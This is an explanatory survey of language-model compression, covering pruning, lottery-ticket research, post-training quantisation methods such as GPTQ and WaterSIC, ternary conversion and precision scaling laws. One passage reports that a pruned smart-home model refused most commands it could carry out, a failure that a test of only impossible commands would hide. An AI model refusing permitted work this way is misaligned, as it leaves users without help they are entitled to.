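Nguyen and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no retraining. They average the difference between the model's internal values when it finishes and when it loops, and add this difference to the internal values while the model writes. This improved accuracy and reduced looping in six models. It can't repair every failure, since more than half of the unfinished attempts did not contain a correct answer the model could have stopped at.

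Better calibration data also helps. SparseGPT usually uses ordinary web text for calibration, which gives little information about which weights matter in a long calculation. *OBC-Prune* (2026) calibrates it on reasoning instead and takes into account how much each step contributes to the outcome. Up to 30% sparsity, this made almost no difference. At 70%, a 7-billion-weight reasoning model still had an accuracy of about 46%, but at 80% its accuracy collapsed, as it did with the other methods. A 1.5-billion-weight model had an accuracy of about 6% at 70% sparsity, compared with less than 5% for the alternatives.

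Pruning can also make a model refuse too often. In the smart-home experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that an unpruned Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of the commands it could have carried out. After they removed half the model with FLAP and fine-tuned it, it refused 80.8% of them. The pruned model also refused 99.9% of impossible commands, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test that included only those.

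### When the importance score misleads

Some pruning methods try to protect reasoning by measuring how much each part of a model contributes to it. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) shows that a small choice in this measurement can ruin the result. Mishra scored each attention head by replacing its output with its average value and recording how much the loss rose. The loss must be measured on some set of tokens, and the final answer is an obvious candidate.

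Scoring heads on the final answer works badly because the model has usually stated that answer in its chain of thought already and only has to copy it, so the loss on those tokens is close to zero whichever head is removed. In one reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, a single head received 97% of the total importance and the order of the other 335 was nearly arbitrary. Deleting the 40 lowest-ranked heads left accuracy on GSM8K 27.6 points lower than when Mishra scored the heads on the chain of thought instead. In a second model of the same size, the difference was 32.2 points. Even with the better score, pruning was not lossless, because Mishra had chosen the number of heads to delete so that accuracy would fall to half its original level.

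The results were inconclusive for two models with 7 billion weights. The difference was 20.5 points in one and −1.1 in the other, with wide margins of error in both. Perplexity didn't help in choosing between the scores. In the model with the 20.5-point difference, the version that solved fewer problems had a slightly lower loss on the chain of thought. Mishra points out that the closest published methods don't score final answers, so the experiment is a warning about a tempting mistake and doesn't invalidate their results.

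Mishra tried the same measurement on single feed-forward neurons and found effects too small to distinguish from rounding error. Rankings of the neurons from two halves of the calibration data were unrelated. The rankings became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons, and a group's effect usually had the opposite sign to the sum of its members' effects. Siam and colleagues destroyed their models' performance by removing the 10% of neurons most specific to the task. The two findings are compatible because 10% of the neurons in a model of this size is about 25,000, far more than the roughly 100 Mishra needed for reproducible rankings.

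## Lottery tickets: whether the surviving weights were special from the start

Pruning reduces the computation needed to run a network, but the full network has to be trained first. Training the small network directly would reduce the computation needed for training too, but it usually works badly because the sparse connections left by pruning learn slowly and less well from fresh random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that these connections can learn very well if each surviving weight starts from the value it had before the full network was trained.

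### The hypothesis and the algorithm

The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a dense network with random initial weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from those same weights, reaches at least the full network's test accuracy in at most as many steps. Formally, let θ₀ be the initial weights, and let the mask m have a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to delete. Suppose that training from θ₀ reaches its lowest loss on held-out examples after j steps, with test accuracy a, and that training from m ⊙ θ₀ reaches its lowest loss after j′ steps, with test accuracy a′, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The hypothesis says that some mask with far fewer ones than entries gives j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because it happened to draw good initial weights.

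They found tickets with iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train it to the end.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes.
4. Reset all the other weights to their values in θ₀.
5. Go back to step 2, until few enough weights remain.

Each round keeps 80% of the weights, so ten rounds leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and twenty leave 1.2%. The algorithm uses the trained values only to choose the mask, then discards them. It is meant to show that a trainable subnetwork exists. It doesn't save computation, since Frankle and Carbin had to train each network 15 or more times in a row.

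### The original experiments

The smallest network, LeNet, had 266,000 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its lowest held-out loss 38% sooner than the full network did. At 13.5%, its test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and accuracy dropped back to the full network's level only when 3.6% of the weights were left.

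As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's connections but gave them new random weights. These re-randomised copies began to lose accuracy with 21% of the weights left, whereas the tickets did not until 2.9% were left. At 21%, the ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as its re-randomised copy and was half a percentage point more accurate.

The effects were larger in three convolutional networks with 1.7 to 4.3 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. At best, their tickets learned 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate, and they remained more accurate even when only about 2% of the weights were left. For two of the three, moderately pruned networks given new random weights also matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy, so some of the benefit came from the choice of connections alone.

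The tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so they didn't simply start close to their trained values. Their exact initial values don't seem to matter much either. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that new initial weights also train well as long as each has the same sign as the old one. If so, a ticket's advantage depends on the choice of surviving weights and about one bit for each of them, its initial sign.

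Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, also found tickets in Bayesian neural networks, where every weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. They ran twenty rounds of pruning on two convolutional networks and a small vision transformer. Up to 90% sparsity, the tickets matched the dense networks in almost all cases.

### From good subnetworks to the success of large networks

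Frankle and Carbin also proposed an explanation for why large networks are easier to train than small ones. Their explanation has five premises, some better supported than others.

1. *Most of a trained network's weights can go without a loss of accuracy.* Many pruning experiments on image networks support this, provided the remaining weights get some retraining.
2. *The surviving connections, reset to their initial values, train as well as the full network.* The experiments above support this for small networks.
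3. *They train well because of those initial values.* The control with new random weights supports this at high sparsity.
4. *A larger network contains more subnetworks, so it is more likely to contain one with good initial weights.* It certainly contains more of them, but the experiments did not measure how the probability grows.
5. *Ordinary training works by finding such a subnetwork and training it.* Frankle and Carbin call this a conjecture and did not test it.

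If all five are true, large networks succeed because they contain many candidate subnetworks, just as buying more lottery tickets raises the chance of winning. If one subnetwork in a million had good initial weights, and the draws were independent, a network with a million candidates would have a 63% chance of containing a good one, and a network with ten million would almost certainly contain one.

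The existence of tickets is poor evidence that ordinary training works by finding them, because the algorithm uses the trained weights to choose which ones to keep. In a network of 266,000 weights, the choice of which 11% to keep can carry up to about 130,000 bits of information. A subnetwork chosen this way could do well even if the full network's training had relied on all its weights together.

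### Larger networks need a later starting point

Resetting the surviving weights to their initial values stopped working in larger networks. Frankle and Carbin had already noticed that their two deepest networks yielded tickets only if training began with a low learning rate. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, then tested standard image networks with their usual settings. They found that rewinding the surviving weights to their values from shortly after the start of training worked. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the training data.

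| Network and data | Full network | Survivors reset to the start | Survivors with new random weights | Rewinding point that restores accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | The start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | About step 500 (0.8% of training) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | About step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | About epoch 5 (5.5%) |
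| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | About epoch 6 (3.5%) |

In the four larger networks, the original initial weights were worth nothing, as new random ones did equally well.

Frankle and colleagues traced the difference to the random order in which training presents the data. They trained two copies of a network from the same weights but with different data orders, and then measured the error of weighted averages of their final weights, (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, for α between 0 and 1. If the error hardly rises along this line, both copies have ended up in the same low-error region, and the network is "stable". LeNet was stable from the start. In the larger networks, averaging two copies that separated at the start gave an error close to that of random guessing, but copies that separated a little later ended up in the same region. The very sparse subnetworks matched the full network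 only when rewound to a point at which they were stable.

Rewinding saves the claim that small trainable subnetworks exist early in training, but gives up the claim that their random initial weights made them special. By epoch 5, ResNet-50 has trained on more than a million images five times, so its weights are no longer a random draw. Frankle and colleagues therefore stopped calling these subnetworks "winning tickets" and called them "matching" instead.

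### The objection from fresh initial weights

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, questioned whether the initial values matter at all. They removed 95% of the weights from VGG-16 in one step and trained the remainder on CIFAR-10, once from the original initial weights and once from new ones. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, the original weights gave 93.2% accuracy and the new ones 93.1%, a difference within the noise. At a learning rate of 0.01, the original weights gave 92.6% and the new ones 91.8%. But at that rate even the unpruned network reached only 92.7%, a point less than at the usual rate. The advantage of a winning ticket therefore seemed to come from a poorly chosen learning rate.

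Frankle and Carbin replied that the answer depends on the sparsity. They confirmed that VGG-19 can lose 80% of its weights and still train well from new random values. However, when they raised the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training, they found winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights, and these did much worse when given new random values. Frankle and colleagues later used rewinding to locate the boundaries between sparsity ranges. VGG-16 can lose weights at random without harm until 16.8% are left. Between 16.8% and 1.2%, only subnetworks from iterative magnitude pruning match the full network, and below 1.2%, no subnetwork does. For ResNet-20, which has far fewer weights to spare, the boundaries are 80% and 13.4%.

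So the two groups were partly studying different ranges. When a network has a large surplus of weights, almost any sufficiently large part of it will train, so it doesn't matter whether the surviving weights were special.

Some of Liu and colleagues' own results also favour inherited weights. After they deleted 60% of the convolutional weights in ResNet-50, fine-tuning the surviving trained weights gave 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, while training the same connections from new random values gave 74.9%, even with twice as many epochs. Their case against inherited weights was stronger for structured pruning, where new random weights did as well as or better than fine-tuning (73.0% against 72.6% for one pruned ResNet-34). *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) attributes this to a badly chosen learning rate during fine-tuning and reports that fine-tuning does better when the rate is well chosen. In Xu and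 colleagues' comparison on a Llama-style model, which approach did better depended on the pruning method.

### What the mask carries over from training

*Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) argues that a lottery ticket succeeds mainly by relearning a solution that training has already found. The ticket's mask comes from the end of training, while its weights are reset to their values from near the beginning. In ResNet-50 with 80% of the weights removed, a ticket reached 75.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.8% for the full network and about 70.6% for a sparse network with random initial weights. The ticket's starting point already lay in the same basin of the loss as the pruned, trained network that supplied its mask, and after training the two computed very similar functions.

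Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, describe the same thing geometrically. Fixing some weights at zero confines training to a slice of weight space. A mask from a successful pruning round picks out a slice that is known to cross the low-error region found in the previous round, unlike the random slices used to measure intrinsic dimension. Training from the rewinding point is robust enough to return to that region.

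This also explains why the algorithm removes only about 20% of the weights at a time. Removing many at once moves the network so far that the new slice may miss the region. Paul and colleagues show that the flatter the loss is, as measured by the Hessian, the more weights one round can remove. Retraining between rounds then produces a new set of small weights that the next round can remove.

A mask made for one network fails on another whose training leads to a different region, as expected if the mask is specific to a region. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, suspected that much of this mismatch comes from neuron order. Two networks trained from different random weights may learn similar neurons in different positions, so a mask made for the first deletes the wrong connections in the second. The researchers trained both networks in full,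 matched neurons that responded alike, and reordered the mask accordingly. On several image networks, the reordered mask clearly beat the original, especially at high sparsity, and it worked better in wider networks, where the neurons were easier to match. The method still required rewinding the weights to a point after the start of training.

Because the neurons in a layer can be in any order, every good mask has an enormous number of equivalents, each suited to different initial weights. Good combinations of mask and weights are therefore plentiful, but a mask taken from another network is unlikely to suit a given set of initial weights.

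The mask also depends on the data. Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2026), in *One Loop, Two Gains*, pruned image networks while the training set was still growing. When they found a mask once and froze it, it fitted the data less and less well as the set grew. When they instead let some deleted connections return before each round of training, the sparse networks matched the dense ones at up to 95% sparsity.

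### A toy model in which the features are visible

In most networks, nobody can say which features a ticket preserves. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) therefore studies tiny networks, mostly with 16 or 32 hidden neurons, trained to evaluate logical formulas such as "A, B, C and D are all true, or E, F, G and H are". A neuron can detect one of these clauses by having positive weights on the clause's four variables and a threshold that it crosses only when all four are true. One neuron can detect several clauses, but they interfere with each other if there are too many.

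In one typical run, the full network reached 97.8% accuracy. Keeping only the largest quarter of the trained weights reduced this to 72.5%. Applying the same mask to the *initial* weights gave 85.6% before any further training, because deleting the other weights by itself produced many of the right patterns. Sparse training then raised accuracy to 96.3%.

The retrained network often detected a clause in a different neuron from the one the full network had used. In one case, training moved a clause away from a neuron that would otherwise have had to detect four clauses. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a family of places where useful features can form, rather than particular weights or neurons. These places start close to the right pattern, so luck in the initial weights matters. But many arrangements of the same features work equally well, so tickets are more common than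 they would be if only one exact set of weights worked. Bebchuk and Shavit do not claim that their result holds for large networks.

### The strong version: good subnetworks without training

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that already performs well with every weight left at its random value. Zhou and colleagues found the first signs of this when they applied masks to untrained networks and got 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%.

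The strong version of the hypothesis has a proof, unlike the original. Kumar and Natale (2025), in *Quantization vs Pruning*, credit the first proof to Malach and colleagues in 2020. Malach and colleagues showed that, for any target network with ℓ layers of width d, a random network with 2ℓ layers and width of order d⁵ℓ² almost certainly contains a close approximation. Later that year, two other groups reduced the required width to order d log(dℓ).

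These later proofs rely on the subset-sum problem, which asks for a selection from a list of numbers that adds up to a given target. Suppose the target network has a weight of 0.29, and the random network offers these six numbers in its place:

0.62, −0.41, 0.27, −0.15, 0.08, −0.83

Keeping 0.62, −0.41 and 0.08 from a list of six numbers and deleting the other three gives 0.29. If the target were 0.30, the same selection would miss it by 0.01. Six numbers have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count, so the best available error shrinks exponentially as the list grows. The list length needed to get within ε of the target is therefore proportional to log(1/ε).

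Each number on the list is the product of two random weights, one leading into an extra neuron and one leading out of it, so the random network needs twice as many layers. ReLU blocks negative signals, so some of the extra neurons handle positive inputs and others handle negative ones. Repeating this for every weight rebuilds the whole target network.

Kumar and Natale extended the proof to quantised networks, whose weights are all multiples of some step δ, so a sum can equal its target exactly. They used a known result about dividing random whole numbers into two groups with a given difference. For n whole numbers drawn at random between −M and M, an exact solution almost certainly exists when n is large and exceeds log₂ M by a constant factor. With steps of 0.01, M is 100 and log₂ M is about 6.6, so somewhat more than seven numbers should usually be enough.

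They proved that a random network with 2ℓ layers and width of order d log(1/δ) can be rounded and pruned to compute exactly the same function as any target network of width d on a suitably coarser grid. The output of each layer in the target network is rounded too. They also proved that the logarithmic factor is unavoidable.

Counting bits helps explain the logarithm. Specifying one of the 201 multiples of 0.01 between −1 and 1 takes 7.7 bits, and each decision to keep or delete a random weight supplies at most one bit, so the network needs several random weights for each target weight. All the information about the task is in the mask, so the random network doesn't hold the answer in advance in any useful sense. The theorem gives no efficient way to find the mask, and the general subset-sum problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves all large cases quickly.

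A random network can contain vast numbers of such subnetworks, yet a randomly drawn mask has practically no chance of selecting one. Twenty random multiples of 0.01 between −1 and 1 have about a million subsets, and on average some 2,200 of these, or about one in 470, add up to exactly 0.29. Matching a target network with a thousand weights requires a thousand such sums at once, so there are around 2,200¹⁰⁰⁰ exact solutions, but a random mask has only about a 1 in 470¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being one of them.

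### Random subsets of a pretrained language model

Choosing weights at random does work when the network has already been trained. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a random 1% of the weights in each of three Qwen2.5 language models, and kept the rest at their pretrained values. The models had 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights and were trained on mathematics problems and a sorting task whose answers a program could check.

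Adewuyi and colleagues repeated this with 20 different random selections, and nearly all matched or beat training every weight. Any two selections overlapped no more than chance would predict, so the successes can't have come from a small set of special weights they all shared. They conclude that a pretrained model contains a huge number of workable subsets. Twenty successes in twenty draws would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 86% of such subsets work.

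Performance stayed close to full training down to 0.05% of the weights. It dropped sharply at 0.01%, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller models. The sparse runs needed learning rates at least a hundred times as high as full training and collapsed more often.

The proposed explanation is that each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour only slightly, and that only a few directions in weight space affect this change. If each of these directions is spread over many weights, a large random subset of weights can reproduce a step along any of them. In one of the smaller models, the gradients had an effective rank of about 44, which means that about that many directions accounted for nearly all their variation. This is consistent with the success of the 1% subsets, but it does not predict the subset size at which training fails, since 49,000 weights is over a thousand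 times 44. The experiment that adapted a model with 13 numbers needed only that many because each number changed weights throughout the model, which a single weight cannot do.

Winning tickets in this sense are common, but the term no longer means what it did for Frankle and Carbin. They deleted the weights outside the ticket, whereas here those weights remain in place and do most of the computing. Adewuyi and colleagues cite work on image networks in which random sparse subnetworks did worse than tickets from iterative pruning. Their own runs lasted only 100 to 150 steps, and they expect that harder tasks might need more trainable weights. Their result shows that there are many ways to adjust a trained model, but it doesn't show how much of the model could be removed.

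## Quantisation after training: storing weights in fewer bits

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores each one less precisely. If the weights follow a bell curve and every 128 of them share a scale, rounding them to 4 bits changes the weight vector by about 12% of its length. Rounding to 3 bits changes it by about 27%, as much as deleting the half of the weights closest to zero. Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a trained network without retraining it, so its success depends on how the rounding errors combine with the network's inputs.

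### Rounding to a grid

Suppose a format can store only multiples of a step s. Rounding a weight to the nearest multiple leaves an error between −s/2 and s/2. If all errors in that range are equally likely, their mean square is s²/12, so a step of 0.02 gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.0058. Adding one bit doubles the number of values the format can store, which halves the step over the same range and divides the mean squared error by four.

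A neuron's output error is the sum of its weights' errors, each multiplied by the matching input. The signs of these errors are close to random, so they mostly cancel, as they do when the last mantissa bits are random. With a step of 0.02, the typical rounding error per weight is 0.0058, so with 4,096 inputs of size 1 the typical output error is 0.0058 × √4,096 = 0.37.

A rounding error of 0.37 matters much less when the neuron's output is large. If the weights are unrelated to the inputs and have a standard deviation of 0.05, the output is typically about 3.2, so the relative error is still 12%. But when a neuron detects a pattern it has learned, most of the products of its weights and inputs have the same sign. If all of them did, the output would be about 160 and the relative error only 0.2%.

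### Outliers in weights and inputs

This estimate fails when a few weights or inputs are much larger than the rest. If the largest weight in a row is 0.07, a 4-bit grid from −7 to 7 needs a step of 0.01. If one weight in that row were 1.4, the step would have to be 0.2, and all the others would round to zero. Large inputs instead multiply the rounding error of the weights applied to them. If one of 4,096 inputs is 100 times as large as the others, it causes 71% of the squared output error.

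The simplest remedy is to give each small group of weights its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only in its own group. A 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight. NVFP4, which *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) describes as popular, has an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, so it takes 4.5 bits per weight. Groups help even without outliers. If the weights follow a bell curve, the largest of 4,096 is typically 3.8 standard deviations from zero and the largest of 128 only 2.8, so the smaller group cuts the squared error by almost half.

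A second remedy protects the most important channels, where a channel is one input and the weights that multiply it. AWQ enlarges the weights of these channels before rounding and shrinks their inputs by the same factor. Multiplying the weights by 4 and dividing their input by 4, for example, leaves the layer's function unchanged but cuts the effect of those weights' rounding errors to a quarter, provided the group's rounding step stays the same. SmoothQuant uses the same rescaling to shrink unusually large inputs when the inputs must be rounded too.

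Rotation spreads an outlier over many channels. For any rotation matrix V, Wx = (WV)(Vᵀx), so rotating the inputs and the weights together doesn't change the output. A suitable rotation turns the input (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but half the peak. With 4,096 channels, the same kind of rotation makes a lone outlier 64 times smaller. QuIP and QuaRot use random rotations, while SpinQuant learns them.

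### GPTQ, one column at a time

Rounding each weight to its nearest grid point ignores correlations between the inputs. GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues published in 2022, makes use of them to cancel errors. Like SparseGPT, it tries to preserve a layer's outputs on some calibration text, and it works as follows:

1. Run the calibration text through the model and record how strongly each pair of the layer's inputs varies together.
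2. Round one column of the weight matrix, which holds all the weights that multiply one input.
3. Shift the columns that are still unrounded so that they cancel as much as possible of the resulting output error.
4. Round the next column, starting from its shifted values, and continue until no columns are left.

Suppose a neuron has two weights of 0.4, which must be rounded to whole numbers, and two equally strong inputs with a correlation of 0.9. Plain rounding sets both weights to 0, and the mean squared output error is 0.608. GPTQ sets the first weight to 0, then raises the second by 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.76, which rounds to 1. The second weight is now further from its original value than under plain rounding, but the output error falls to 0.088. This reduction is larger than the average over random weights, which is 40% for the same inputs.

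GPTQ approximates the best possible rounding, which is NP-hard to find exactly. Lifar and colleagues credit two papers from 2026 with showing that it is equivalent to Babai's algorithm, a 1986 method for finding a nearby point in a lattice. GPTQ beats plain rounding by a wide margin at low precision. On Qwen3-8B, which has a perplexity of 9.73 before rounding, plain rounding gives 10.3 at 4.125 bits per weight and GPTQ gives 10.1. At 3.125 bits, the figures are 16.3 and 12.8. At 2.125 bits, GPTQ gives 57.5, while plain rounding makes the model unusable, with a perplexity of about 20 billion.

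### Reverse waterfilling

Standard GPTQ gives every weight the same number of bits, although some directions of the input vary far more than others. Information theory gives the best allocation. A number drawn from a bell curve with variance v and described in R bits has a mean squared error of at least v/4^R. One more bit therefore removes three quarters of the remaining error, wherever one spends it, and it does most good in the direction where the error is currently largest. Always spending the next fraction of a bit there brings the errors down to a common level τ:

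bits for direction i = ½ log₂(vᵢ/τ) if vᵢ is above τ, and otherwise 0

error in direction i = τ if vᵢ is above τ, and otherwise vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the variance of the weights times the variance of the inputs along direction i. The rule is called reverse waterfilling because τ acts like a water level, and a direction with vᵢ below τ gets no bits.

For example, suppose the weights have variance 1, the inputs have variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the error level is 0.04. Waterfilling gives the strong direction ½ log₂ 25 = 2.32 bits and the weak one none, so the errors are 0.04 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.025. Splitting the same 2.32 bits equally would divide the error in each direction by five, to 0.2 and 0.002, with a mean of about 0.10. An equal split would need one more bit per weight to match waterfilling.

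A direction that gets no bits is pruned, because the decoder can only set that component of the weights to zero. Pruning is thus the limiting case of quantisation, and the best code for a layer generally uses both. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) derives the same rule for ordinary rounding grids, where the weak directions round to zero. Lifar and colleagues also found inputs that hardly vary, especially in early layers, and set the weight columns for those inputs to zero.

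### How close practical methods come to the limit

A direct implementation of waterfilling would have to store the directions, which for a layer with n inputs form an n × n matrix, about as large as the weights. WaterSIC avoids this by keeping the original columns and running GPTQ with a different step for each one. A column's step is inversely proportional to the size of the part of its input that cannot be predicted from the inputs whose weights have not yet been rounded, so each column contributes the same output error. WaterSIC then compresses the rounded integers with an entropy code, so outliers need no special treatment.

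Let pᵢ be the variance of that unpredictable part for input i. With many bits per weight, GPTQ's error is proportional to the arithmetic mean of the pᵢ and WaterSIC's to their geometric mean, which is never larger. For uncorrelated inputs with variances of 1 and 0.01, these means are 0.505 and 0.1, so WaterSIC needs 1.17 fewer bits per weight for the same error. In theory, GPTQ can be arbitrarily far from optimal. For any inputs, WaterSIC's error is 2πe/12 ≈ 1.42 times the theoretical minimum, equivalent to 0.255 extra bits per weight, because it rounds numbers one at a time instead of jointly.

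The proof assumes that the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, that the layer has very many outputs and that the error approaches zero. It therefore doesn't cover precisions of 1 or 2 bits, where some directions may get no bits. It also concerns the output error of one layer, which is only a proxy for the loss of the whole model.

Rotation seems to get most of the same benefit on real models. Using inputs measured in Llama-3-8B, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy calculated that GPTQ with a random rotation needs only about 0.1 bit more than WaterSIC. Li (2026), in *How Much Does Random Rotation Help GPTQ?*, worked out how large this gap can become, which they had left open. If the largest input variance is 10,000 times the smallest, the gap can reach 2.56 bits with rotation and 4.32 without it. But on 96 sets of inputs from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, the gap after rotation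 had a median of 0.04 bit and a maximum of 0.36. Real inputs have very large variance in a few directions and similar variances in the rest, and rotation handles that pattern well. All these comparisons assume entropy coding, so they don't carry over directly to fixed 4-bit formats.

The table gives Lifar and colleagues' perplexities on Wikipedia text for Llama-3.2-1B, which has a perplexity of 9.76 before quantisation. The last column shows WaterSIC after further training of the scales alone, with the integers frozen.

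| Bits per weight | GPTQ with entropy coding | WaterSIC | WaterSIC with tuned scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.66 | 9.92 | 9.91 |
| 3 | 13.99 | 10.57 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 86.80 | 16.19 | 13.59 |
| 1 | over 1,000 (at 1.52 bits) | 82.44 | 30.47 |

For small changes, the Hessian estimate predicts that the loss rises in proportion to the squared error. If this holds, each bit removed should multiply the rise by about four. Without tuning, WaterSIC raises the loss by 0.023 bits per token at 4 bits per weight, 0.115 at 3, 0.73 at 2 and 3.1 at 1. These rises grow by successive factors of 4.9, 6.3 and 4.2, so the estimate is roughly right even when the loss rises sharply.

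On Qwen3-8B, WaterSIC reached a perplexity of 10.03 at 3.125 bits, and tuning the scales lowered it to 9.73, the same as the original model. At 4.125 bits the tuned model scored 9.67, better than the original. The tuning probably fitted the model slightly better to this kind of text, since rounding can't add knowledge. Lifar and colleagues did not measure the format's decoding speed, and they tested only small and medium-sized models.

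### Ternary versions of finished models

A ternary weight takes one of three values, −1, 0 or +1, times a scale, and three equally likely values carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Most ternary models have been trained with such weights from the start, but recent work also converts models after training. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) describe one such conversion in *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B*, a report from the company OneBit AI. They first rotated the weights and subtracted each row's average, then replaced clearly positive remainders with +1, clearly negative ones with −1 and the rest with 0. They gave the most sensitive few per cent of the weights a second ternary digit to encode the error left by the first, and used GPTQ's error correction to spread the remaining error over later columns.

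The converted weights took 1.641 bits each. Average accuracy over ten comparisons fell from 64.5% to 54.7%. Perplexity rose by a factor of 1.37 on the kind of text used for calibration and by 1.46 on general web text, so testing on calibration text understates the loss. The file shrank only from 8.29 to 3.96 gibibytes, partly because nearly a fifth of the parameters stayed in 16 bits. The conversion was not shown to increase speed, and in one small test ternary multiplication was 4.6 times slower than ordinary multiplication.

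Many weights in ternary models are set to zero, which effectively removes them. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, counted the zeros in 29 ternary models. In five converted Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, between 33% and 51% of the weights were zero. In most models trained as ternary, the share was around 40%. Because the three possible values are not equally common, the weights can be compressed below 1.58 bits each. One bit can record whether a weight is zero, and only the nonzero weights need a second bit, for their sign. With 51.5% zeros, this averages 1.485 bits per weight.

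A fixed amount of memory can hold a large model at few bits per weight or a smaller one at more, and these results don't establish which precision makes the best use of it. Lifar and colleagues cite two estimates of the best precision, one below 2 bits per weight and the other slightly above 3.

### Longer training and harder rounding

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that the same rounding does more damage to models that have trained on more data. They trained language models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, up to about 1,000 tokens per parameter, and rounded the weights with GPTQ. The resulting rise in loss followed

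δ = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits per weight after rounding and C a constant. Doubling the data makes the damage 42% larger, and doubling the model makes it 21% smaller. Each bit removed multiplies it by 5.4, somewhat more than the factor of four that squared error alone would suggest. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with AWQ and with plain rounding, though the constants differed.

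The formula implies that extra training can make a rounded model worse. Before rounding, the loss follows a standard scaling law, A/N^α + B/D^β + E, in which more data always helps but helps less and less. After rounding, one must add δ, which keeps growing with D. The two effects balance at a critical amount of data,

D_crit = (βB N^0.34 e^(P/0.59) / (0.51 C))^(1/(0.51 + β))

and beyond it every further token raises the loss of the rounded model. Kumar and colleagues saw this happen in their smallest model. With their fitted β of about 0.50, each additional bit of precision raises D_crit 5.4-fold, so at 8 bits the limit lies far beyond any realistic data set. They expect noticeable damage at around 5 bits in models with many more than 1,000 tokens per parameter.

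They also varied the precision during training, in 465 runs altogether. Low precision acted as if the model had fewer parameters:

N_eff = N (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

The three precisions are those of the weights, the values passed between layers, and the key-value cache, where attention stores its results for earlier tokens. Each γ measures how sensitive the corresponding part is to low precision. By this fit, a model trained with 4-bit weights and everything else in high precision behaves like one with roughly three quarters as many parameters.

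The full law replaces N with N_eff throughout and multiplies δ by a correction factor. For the weights, this factor is 1 − e^(−C_w(P_w − P)), where C_w is another fitted constant. It is zero if the model was trained at P, the precision its weights will have after rounding, and approaches one as the training precision P_w rises further above P. A model trained with coarse weights has adapted to them, so it loses less from further rounding. The full law accounts for 90% of the variation in the measured damage.

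Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model compresses more information into its weights as it trains on more data, so disturbing the weights does more harm. If so, training gradually uses up redundancy. The formula, extrapolated to Llama 3 8B and its 15 trillion tokens, gives about seven times as much damage as it does for their largest model when trained on 26 billion tokens. That is a very long extrapolation, and Kumar and colleagues warn that the constants depend on the architecture and the data.

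### The learning rate matters more than the token count

Later evidence confirms that training makes models more sensitive to rounding, but it also shows that most of the increase comes at the end. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) rounded hundreds of intermediate versions of models from six open families, with up to 32 billion parameters and trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. One of these models, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage from 4-bit rounding grew quickly at the beginning, then stayed nearly level for trillions of tokens. It did not rise sharply again until the developers lowered the learning rate towards zero, as is usual at the end of training.

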